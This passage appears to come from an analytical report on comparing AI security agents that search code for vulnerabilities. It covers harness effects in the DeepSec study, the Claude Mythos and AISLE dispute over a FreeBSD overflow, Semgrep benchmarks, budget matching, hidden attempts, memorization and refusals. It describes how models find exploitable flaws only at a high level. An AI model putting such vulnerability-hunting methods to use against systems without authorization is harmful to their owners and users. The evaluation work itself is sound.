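The study tested how much the harness matters, and for which models. The researchers varied what DeepSec showed each of four models during the search, and kept file selection and self-review the same.

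The minimal prompt is a few sentences asking the model to review source code for vulnerabilities. DeepSec's much longer engineered prompt tells the model to think like an attacker, defines the severity levels, lists about 27 categories of flaw and explains which protections make a suspected flaw harmless. The final version keeps the engineered prompt and adds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The researchers built it with the static analyzer CodeQL and added notes on where an attacker's data enters the program and which sensitive operations it might reach.

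The main result compares the minimal prompt with the final version, weighting each flaw by severity. The weighted yield rose by 86 percent for Gemma, 36 percent for GLM-5.1, 20 percent for Composer-2.5 and 2 percent for GPT-5.5. This suggests a better harness helps weak models most.

However, the comparison changes the prompt and the context at the same time. The unweighted counts for all three versions give a different impression of the call graph:

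| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Only Gemma found more flaws with the call graph than with the engineered prompt alone. Its severity-weighted score rose from 54 with the minimal prompt to 100.5 with the final version. Multiplying its published score per dollar by its cost per run gives about 78 for the engineered prompt alone, so even for Gemma, the prompt accounts for about half of the gain.

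The middle column also calls for caution because some of its runs, which come from the main 24-configuration benchmark, differ from the others in more than the prompt. GLM-5.1 cost about $71 per run in that benchmark, compared with $13 with the minimal prompt and $24 with the call graph.

The comparison also included five other kinds of added context, all with the engineered prompt. GLM-5.1 found between 31.5 and 40.5 flaws with these, much closer to its result with the minimal prompt than to 71.5. If the engineered prompt caused the jump to 71.5, every kind of added context, including plain project documentation, must have undone most of it. More likely, something else made the benchmark runs more thorough. Composer-2.5 has a similar gap in cost, about $20 per run against $5 to $7. For Gemma and GPT-5.5, the engineered prompt cost about the same with and without the call graph, so their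 rows are better evidence of the prompt's effect.

Chance is another problem with only two runs of each version:

| Model | Minimal prompt, runs 1 and 2 | Engineered prompt and call graph, runs 1 and 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16, 10 | 26, 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36, 25 | 29, 55 |
| Composer-2.5 | 74, 71 | 90, 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88, 72 | 78, 82 |

For Gemma and Composer-2.5, both runs of the final version beat both runs with the minimal prompt. GLM-5.1's average gain depends entirely on one run that found 55 flaws. GPT-5.5's results under the two setups overlap completely. The data support a real gain for Gemma and Composer-2.5 from the harness changes as a whole, but are too limited to establish the study's claim that the benefit shrinks steadily as models get stronger.

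GLM-5.1 produced 11.5 more valid findings with the final version than with the minimal prompt, but also about 13 more false ones, which raised its false-report rate from 13.3 to 29.4 percent. GPT-5.5 did not find more flaws with the final version, but its false-report rate fell from 10.0 to 5.3 percent. The engineered prompt alone accounted for most of that drop, lowering the rate to 6.5 percent.

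GPT-5.5 did find 91 flaws per run with a call graph built by a different tool, Trailmark. The researchers had sensibly named the CodeQL version as their main test in advance. If they had instead picked whichever of the six kinds of context scored best, chance would probably have inflated the result.

One of the six gave the model a small part of the graph and a tool for looking up the rest. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every batch of files, while Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 batches in each run. A harness designer who adds a tool has to check the logs to see whether the model calls it.

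Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested the call graph on the 21 CyberGym files with known flaws. Every model improved, but by only one or two files: Composer-2.5 went from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1 from 8 to 10 and Gemma from 4 to 5. The runs with and without the call graph apparently both used the engineered prompt, so this comparison isolates the call graph's effect better than the headline comparison does. In the Conduit results, by contrast, adding the call graph to that prompt lowered the yield of three models. The call graph may be more useful for C and C++ code, or these small differences may be noise.

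### What could change the ranking

GLM-5.3 found the most security flaws in both runs of the main benchmark, but many of the rankings below it are unstable. GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 10th in the first run, with 77 flaws, to 2nd in the second, with 110. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 35 flaws to 64, but its reasoning setting also changed between the runs, so chance may not be the only cause.

The agent software also differed. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Composer-2.5 and Grok 4.6 in Cursor, and GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenCode. The remaining 15 models used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple agent that works through the command line. Comparing GPT-5.6 Luna with GLM-5.3 therefore also compares Codex with mini-SWE-agent.

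Comparisons among the 15 are cleaner. GLM-5.3 found 69 percent more security flaws than GLM-5.1, with about half the false-report rate. Between the 0423 and 0813 versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, yield fell from 69 to 50 flaws per run, but the false-report rate also fell, from 26.3 to 5.5 percent, so which version ranks higher depends on whether they are judged by yield or precision.

Reasoning settings can matter as much as the choice of model. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) tested DeepSec on 50 files from another undisclosed codebase, with 231 known findings that people had judged. GPT-5.6 Luna found 23 of them at medium effort and 53 at extra-high effort, while its cost rose from about $5 to $25. On Conduit, GPT-5.5 ran at extra-high effort and the GPT-5.6 models ran at high effort, but many other models had no comparable setting.

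The $0.05 per finding for GLM-5.3-Flash is an estimate based on later list prices, because the model was free during testing. Billing methods alone are unlikely to explain cost differences as large as ten or twenty times, like those between Luna and the most expensive configurations.

The ranking of the models also depends on the code. On Conduit, Luna found 105.5 security flaws per run and Claude Opus 5 found 76.5, both at high effort. In Ubl and Dodds's test, Opus 5 had 57 known findings at only medium effort, while Luna had 53 at extra-high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent. It led that test with 71 findings, and about 4 percent of its reports were false, compared with 5.9 percent on Conduit.

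GLM-5.3's 60.4 percent is its share of the flaws that at least one of the 24 configurations found. This differs from recall because it leaves out flaws that all 24 missed. Ubl and Dodds measured recall against a list that did not depend on what the tested models found, and their best configuration reached 30.7 percent. That list may also be incomplete, but it can include flaws that every model missed.

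## Judging whether two published results can be compared

GLM-5.3's 60.4 percent and the 30.7 percent in Ubl and Dodds's test come from different code and different kinds of list, so we can't use them to rank the two systems. For this reason, the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) looks for patterns across papers instead of ranking systems. A difference in published scores may come from the model, the tools, the context, the number of attempts or the budget.

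### Six checks, in order

The checks below start with the differences that are hardest to correct for. A reader can recalculate a cost at today's prices, but can't work out how a model would have done on code it never saw.

1. Target and version: both systems should search the same version of the same code. If one searches after maintainers have fixed the other's findings, it has fewer and harder bugs left to find.
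2. Information: both should receive the same code, hints and description of what to look for.
3. Attempts or budget: both should get the same number of attempts, or the same limit on tokens, money or review time.
4. Oracle: the same judge or test should apply the same rule to both sets of reports.
5. Deduplication: both counts should use the same unit, preferably root causes.
6. Price date: both costs should use prices from the same day and treat caching and subscriptions the same way.

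A comparison that fails a check may still answer a narrower question. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares nine configurations, some with the benchmark's own prompt and others with their built-in instructions. The mix of prompts would make this a poor test of the models, but the comparison is useful to a customer choosing between finished products. The study attributes every result to the combination of harness and model.

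### Equal runs, tokens, dollars or review hours

"The same budget" can mean several things, and the choice often decides which system wins. Suppose two invented models search for the same known bug:

- The large model finds it in 20 percent of runs. A run uses 1 million tokens, costs $10 and produces one report on average.
- The small model finds it in 4 percent of runs. A run uses 500,000 tokens, costs $0.50 and produces two reports on average.

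Ten runs of the large model have an 89 percent chance of finding the bug. They use 10 million tokens, cost $100 and produce about 10 reports. The table gives the small model the same amount of each resource in turn:

| Held equal | Runs of the small model | Chance that it finds the bug |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 runs | 10 | 34% |
| 10 million tokens | 20 | 56% |
| $100 of model use | 200 | over 99.9% |
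| Time to review 10 reports | 5 | 18% |

Giving each model the same number of runs favors models that do a lot of expensive work in each run, and shows how good a single attempt is. Giving each the same number of tokens favors models that need little text to reach an answer. This comparison is useful when prices are likely to change, although companies divide text into tokens differently. Giving each the same amount of money favors cheap models that can make many attempts, and shows which model a buyer should use today if a program can check the results. Allowing the same number of review hours for each favors precise models, and matters most to maintainers who have little time for review.

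The small model's 200 runs would produce about 400 reports. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 133 hours and cost $12,000 at $90 an hour. If $400 has to cover both the model and the review, it pays for ten runs of the large model but only six of the small one, and those six together have a 22 percent chance of finding the bug.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how a spending limit affects real models. It used Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model attempted 39 puzzles three times, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt for the models below. The researchers then used the logs to determine which attempts would have succeeded within $0.80.

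| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

DeepSeek's lead over Opus shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 12 as the spending limit rises. A limit on tool calls would hurt DeepSeek much more, because it was still solving new puzzles after 800 calls, while most models had stopped improving by about 50. The agents also weren't told their spending limit, and an agent told that it had only 80 cents might have worked differently.

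Raising the spending limit doesn't help equally on every task. When the same researchers had agents investigate simulated break-ins using security logs, doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent.

### Attempts hidden inside a harness

A score labeled "pass@1" should describe one attempt, but a harness can make many attempts before it submits an answer. Suppose a model has o3's record on the Kerberos bug, with 8 correct and 28 false reports per 100 runs. A harness runs the model 20 times, applies a check that passes 90 percent of correct reports and 5 percent of false ones, and submits one of the passing reports at random. The harness's developer reports a pass@1 of 70 percent, almost nine times the bare model's 8 percent.

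| System | Attempts | Selection | Correct submissions |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Bare model | 1 | None | 8% |
| Bare model | 20 | One report at random | 22% |
| Harness | 20 | The check, then one survivor at random | 70% |
| Bare model | 20 | The same check, then one survivor at random | 70% |
| Bare model | 20 | A perfect judge (pass@20) | 81% |

With the same 20 attempts and the same selector, the bare model does exactly as well, so the harness's prompts and tools added nothing in this example. The check raises the result from 22 to 70 percent, but anyone could attach it to another system. Comparing the harness with the bare model's pass@20 would instead be unfair to the harness, because pass@20 assumes a perfect judge and the harness didn't have one.

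Published definitions of an attempt also vary. Kassianik and colleagues let an agent submit up to three answers in each Cybench attempt and still call the result pass@1. A wrong answer to a puzzle does almost no harm, but a bug hunter who sends a maintainer three guesses gives them three reports to review.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, one of its main examples was CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the network file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system. The code copies data from a request into a 128-byte block of memory without checking that the data fits, so an attacker can overflow the block and take full control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues gave each Mythos agent a whole project, a file to concentrate on and the ability to run the program. They essentially asked each agent to find a vulnerability.

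AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes vulnerabilities, responded within two days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight mostly small models the vulnerable FreeBSD function in a single request, which also included context, such as that the length came from a network packet. All eight found the overflow. For the harder OpenBSD flaw from the same announcement, the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved, and only one model worked out the whole problem.

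However, a model that calls every function vulnerable would also score eight out of eight. A reader, Chase Brower, reported that one of the small models still reported the flaw after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the vulnerable code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code also reported one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Fort published these results and said that the surrounding system must catch such errors. He also acknowledged that the tests gave an upper bound on how well the models would do in a search without hints.

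Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test without AISLE's hints. Five models each made eight attempts with the whole FreeBSD file and eight with just the function. Only 2 of the 40 whole-file attempts, both by GPT-5.4, reported the right flaw as the main finding. With the function alone, three models identified it every time.

The ranking in Semgrep's whole-file test depends on the scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight attempts, but only after reporting something else. GPT-5.4 therefore leads 2 to 0 if only the main finding counts, while Opus leads 7 to 2 if any mention counts. Semgrep did not run Mythos, so the test can't show how Mythos would have done with the same prompt.

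AISLE responded to its critics with nano-analyzer, a scanner that processes each file separately. It asks a model to describe the file and where an attacker's data might enter, then to look for flaws, and then to try to reject each finding over several further rounds. *System Over Model* ran it with six models on the whole 1,653-line file. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the patched file. For GPT-OSS-20b, the extra stages removed all three false alarms on the patched code but also caused it to miss the real flaw once. The test did not count other false reports in the patched file against a model.

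Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants and reported several real bugs, some of which maintainers confirmed. The scan answers the objection that small models succeed only when someone gives them the right function, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining findings were false. The post reports no test of nano-analyzer on the OpenBSD flaw.

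In *System Over Model, Tested*, the outside researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner once with each of two open models on about 50 files, including the vulnerable one. Neither scan reported the known flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived screening, of which one was a real defect, but not the known flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the vulnerable file 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time, so the original miss was probably bad luck, while false reports were a more persistent problem.

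clearbluejar added a stage that asks whether an attacker can reach each flaw, which cut the 30 findings to 5. It also kept the known flaw in five out of five separate tests. But the post describes the five survivors as reachable but harmless, so the stage may have discarded the one real defect.

| Test of the FreeBSD flaw | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A project, an assigned file and tools | Mythos found it; number of attempts not published |
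| AISLE, first post | One function, with context | 8 of 8 models found it |
| Semgrep | One file | Main finding in 2 of 40 attempts |
| AISLE, second post | One file, in a three-stage scanner | Found in 13 of 18 runs |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files, in the same scanner | Missing from the final findings of both scans |

AISLE's results are good evidence that cheap models can recognize this flaw once software has picked the file, and that they can find some new bugs in a large codebase. The results don't show that the models match Mythos at searching whole projects.

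Anthropic's best evidence for a difference between models comes from a separate test, in which Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe categories, compared with 595 for Mythos. Mythos also took full control of ten programs, while Opus took control of none. The test matched the number of runs rather than their cost, so running Opus several times for the price of one Mythos run might have narrowed the gap in low-severity crashes.

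Fort's cost comparison is weaker than the detection tests because it compares a price per million tokens ($0.20) with the total cost of a search (tens of thousands of dollars). Comparing total spending would be better. Fort spent under $100 on all the tests and kernel scans, while Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on OpenBSD, but these searches had different targets and results, and neither total includes human review.

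Vidoc Security reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and that scanning each file cost less than $30. At $30 per file, scanning a thousand files would cost more than Anthropic's entire OpenBSD search.

*"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a later post by Fort, compares public CVE credits. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in FreeBSD, and AISLE led five to one in an OpenSSL release. These credits are strong evidence that AISLE's full system finds real vulnerabilities in well-tested software. They don't measure relative ability, because nobody matched the two companies' budgets or search time, and many findings were still private.

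Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that Anthropic's examples may not be representative, since nobody outside Anthropic knows the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output. The Project Glasswing reviews only partly address this, because 21,119 candidates had received no outside review by May 22, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run Mythos and the small models in the same harnesses, on whole projects with undisclosed flaws, with equal budgets and the same reviewers.

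### Semgrep's benchmark and the effect of a weak baseline

Semgrep's June 2026 benchmark keeps the model fixed and changes the harness. All three configurations below use Claude Opus 4.8:

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | Cost per true positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semgrep Multimodal | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |
| Guided prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Claude Security, Anthropic's harness | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |

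Semgrep attributes its lead to coverage. Its software lists every place where a web application accepts requests, then gives the model one place at a time. When a model chooses where to look, it misses up to 90 percent of these places.

The recall figures come from unequal budgets. In code with 1,000 real vulnerabilities, these rates imply that Semgrep's product would find 435 for about $270, while the guided prompt would find 126 for $97. A fair test would therefore give the prompt about 2.8 times as many runs. Even if those runs never found the same bug twice, their combined recall would be only 35 percent, so Semgrep's product would still find more.

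The $72.55 figure is harder to interpret. The guided prompt described the target vulnerabilities, while Claude Security looks for many kinds, according to a later Semgrep post. If it did so here, the figure is the cost of a broad search divided by only some of its results.

In earlier tests, Semgrep's system had seven to eight times the recall of the prompt. That lead fell to 3.5 times after Semgrep improved the prompt, roughly doubling the prompt's recall. About half of the original advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. Another doubling would reduce the lead to 1.7 times without any change to Semgrep's product. Semgrep deserves credit for publishing this, since it sells the winning system, wrote the rival prompt and chose the answer key. Absolute recall is more useful to readers than the multiple. A fairer baseline would come from an independent expert given as much time to tune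 the prompt as Semgrep had to tune its harness, with neither side using the test code.

An August test by the same company fails several of the six checks. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports recall of 13.9 percent for Mythos and 38.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 on flaws that let one user open another user's records. But Mythos ran inside Claude Security, which was also looking for many other flaws, while the other models ran with a standard prompt. A language model scored Mythos's findings, and fixed matching rules scored the other models' findings.

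The denominators may also differ. Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws. The 29.4 percent reported for GPT-5.6 Terra matches 35 out of 119, but no whole number out of 144. Ten of the fifteen rival results in the post fit a total of 119, so Semgrep may have scored them against an older list. The post discloses the differences in harness and judge, but still ranks Mythos 15th of 17 for recall.

### Whether the harness or the model matters more

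In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects results more than the choice among similarly capable models. It calls on researchers to disclose the harness and measure how much of the variation comes from each part of the system. This would help, but the measured shares depend on which systems a researcher includes, because adding one very weak harness or model makes that part look more important.

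*Revelio*, a paper from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "Agent Harness Is as Important as the Model for Cybersecurity." Its system has Claude Haiku 4.5 examine every file for possible flaws, then has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write inputs that trigger them under a memory-error detector. Searching nine heavily fuzzed projects cost about $300. The team reports 19 potential security risks, confirmed 14 of them by hand and requested five CVE numbers. That is about $16 per potential risk, $21 per confirmed issue or $60 per requested CVE.

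These are good results for a cheap search, but they don't support the subtitle. The team reports no test of the same models without the harness, or of a stronger model inside it. A suitable experiment would run two models on the same projects, each with and without Revelio, using the same spending limit and memory-error detector for all four combinations.

### Memorized bugs, refusals and crashes

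Even matched tests can mislead if one model has already seen the answers. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by asking models the questions from their break-in investigations without giving them any logs. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 50.5 percent of the points and GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1 percent. Some answers may be guessable, but the large gap suggests that Sol's score of 91.4 percent with the logs partly reflects prior knowledge. Subtracting the score without logs from the score with them wouldn't correct for this, because an agent might also have found an answer it already knew.

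*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter false alarms, checked in three ways whether models had memorized the test cases. Models given only the names of test files guessed the answers at chance level. A search of 15,636 logs found no statement that a model had seen a case before, but this is weak evidence because a model can use a memorized answer without mentioning it. The best check tested the agent on bugs from 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended, and it still did well. Testing on undisclosed bugs also avoids the memorization problem, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for having Mythos search for new ones.

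Refusals can distort a comparison even more. In the Cybench test, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11, a success rate of 9.4 percent across all attempts, or 100 percent across those it didn't refuse. After the researchers verified their account with OpenAI, Sol scored 87.2 percent. Neither earlier figure was a good estimate of what Sol could do once the account was verified. Verification may not explain the whole change, however, because Sol's score on the break-in investigations fell over the same period.

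Sol also had the lowest cost per solved puzzle before verification, at $0.42, because its refusals cost little. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) excludes Claude and GPT models because of refusals, so its results can't be used to compare the leading models.

Crashed attempts need the same care. MiniMax M3 lost six Cybench attempts to connection and server errors, which the researchers counted as failures. It scored 76.5 percent, but would have scored about 81 percent with those attempts excluded. Researchers should publish both scores, because the lower one reflects the service a customer would have received that week and the higher one is closer to the model's ability.

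### Which comparisons are fair

| Comparison | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in the same harness, with the same code, budget and judge | Fair | Only the model differs |
| One model in two harnesses, with equal total spending and the same judge | Fair | Hidden attempts count toward the budget |
| Two finished products with their own prompts | Fair under a condition | The conclusion must be about the products, not the models inside them |
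| A harness's pass@1 and a bare model's | Fair under a condition | The bare model must get the same budget and selector |
| A company's harness and a prompt that the company wrote | Fair under a condition | Both need equal tuning, away from the test code |
| Costs per bug from different months | Fair under a condition | Someone must recalculate both at the same prices |
| A model that often refuses and one that doesn't | Fair under a condition | The study must count refusals the same way and show them separately |
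| One model given the faulty function and another given the whole project | Unfair | Finding the right code is a large part of the work |
| Precision on two different codebases | Unfair | The number and difficulty of the bugs differ |
| A price per token and the cost of a whole search | Unfair | The first leaves out how many tokens the search needs |
| Two companies' CVE totals | Unfair | Effort, targets and disclosure delays differ |

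### What a report must state

- The code version searched, when its known bugs became public and when the model's training data ended.
- The model, its settings, the harness and everything the model received, including hints.
- The number of runs, the attempts inside each run and the rule for stopping.
- The number of refusals and crashes, and how the study scored them.
- Who or what judged the reports, and by what rule.
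- The number of distinct valid bugs, false reports and unresolved reports.
- The tokens used, the total cost, the date of the prices and the hours of review.
- Who tuned each system, and whether they sell one of them.
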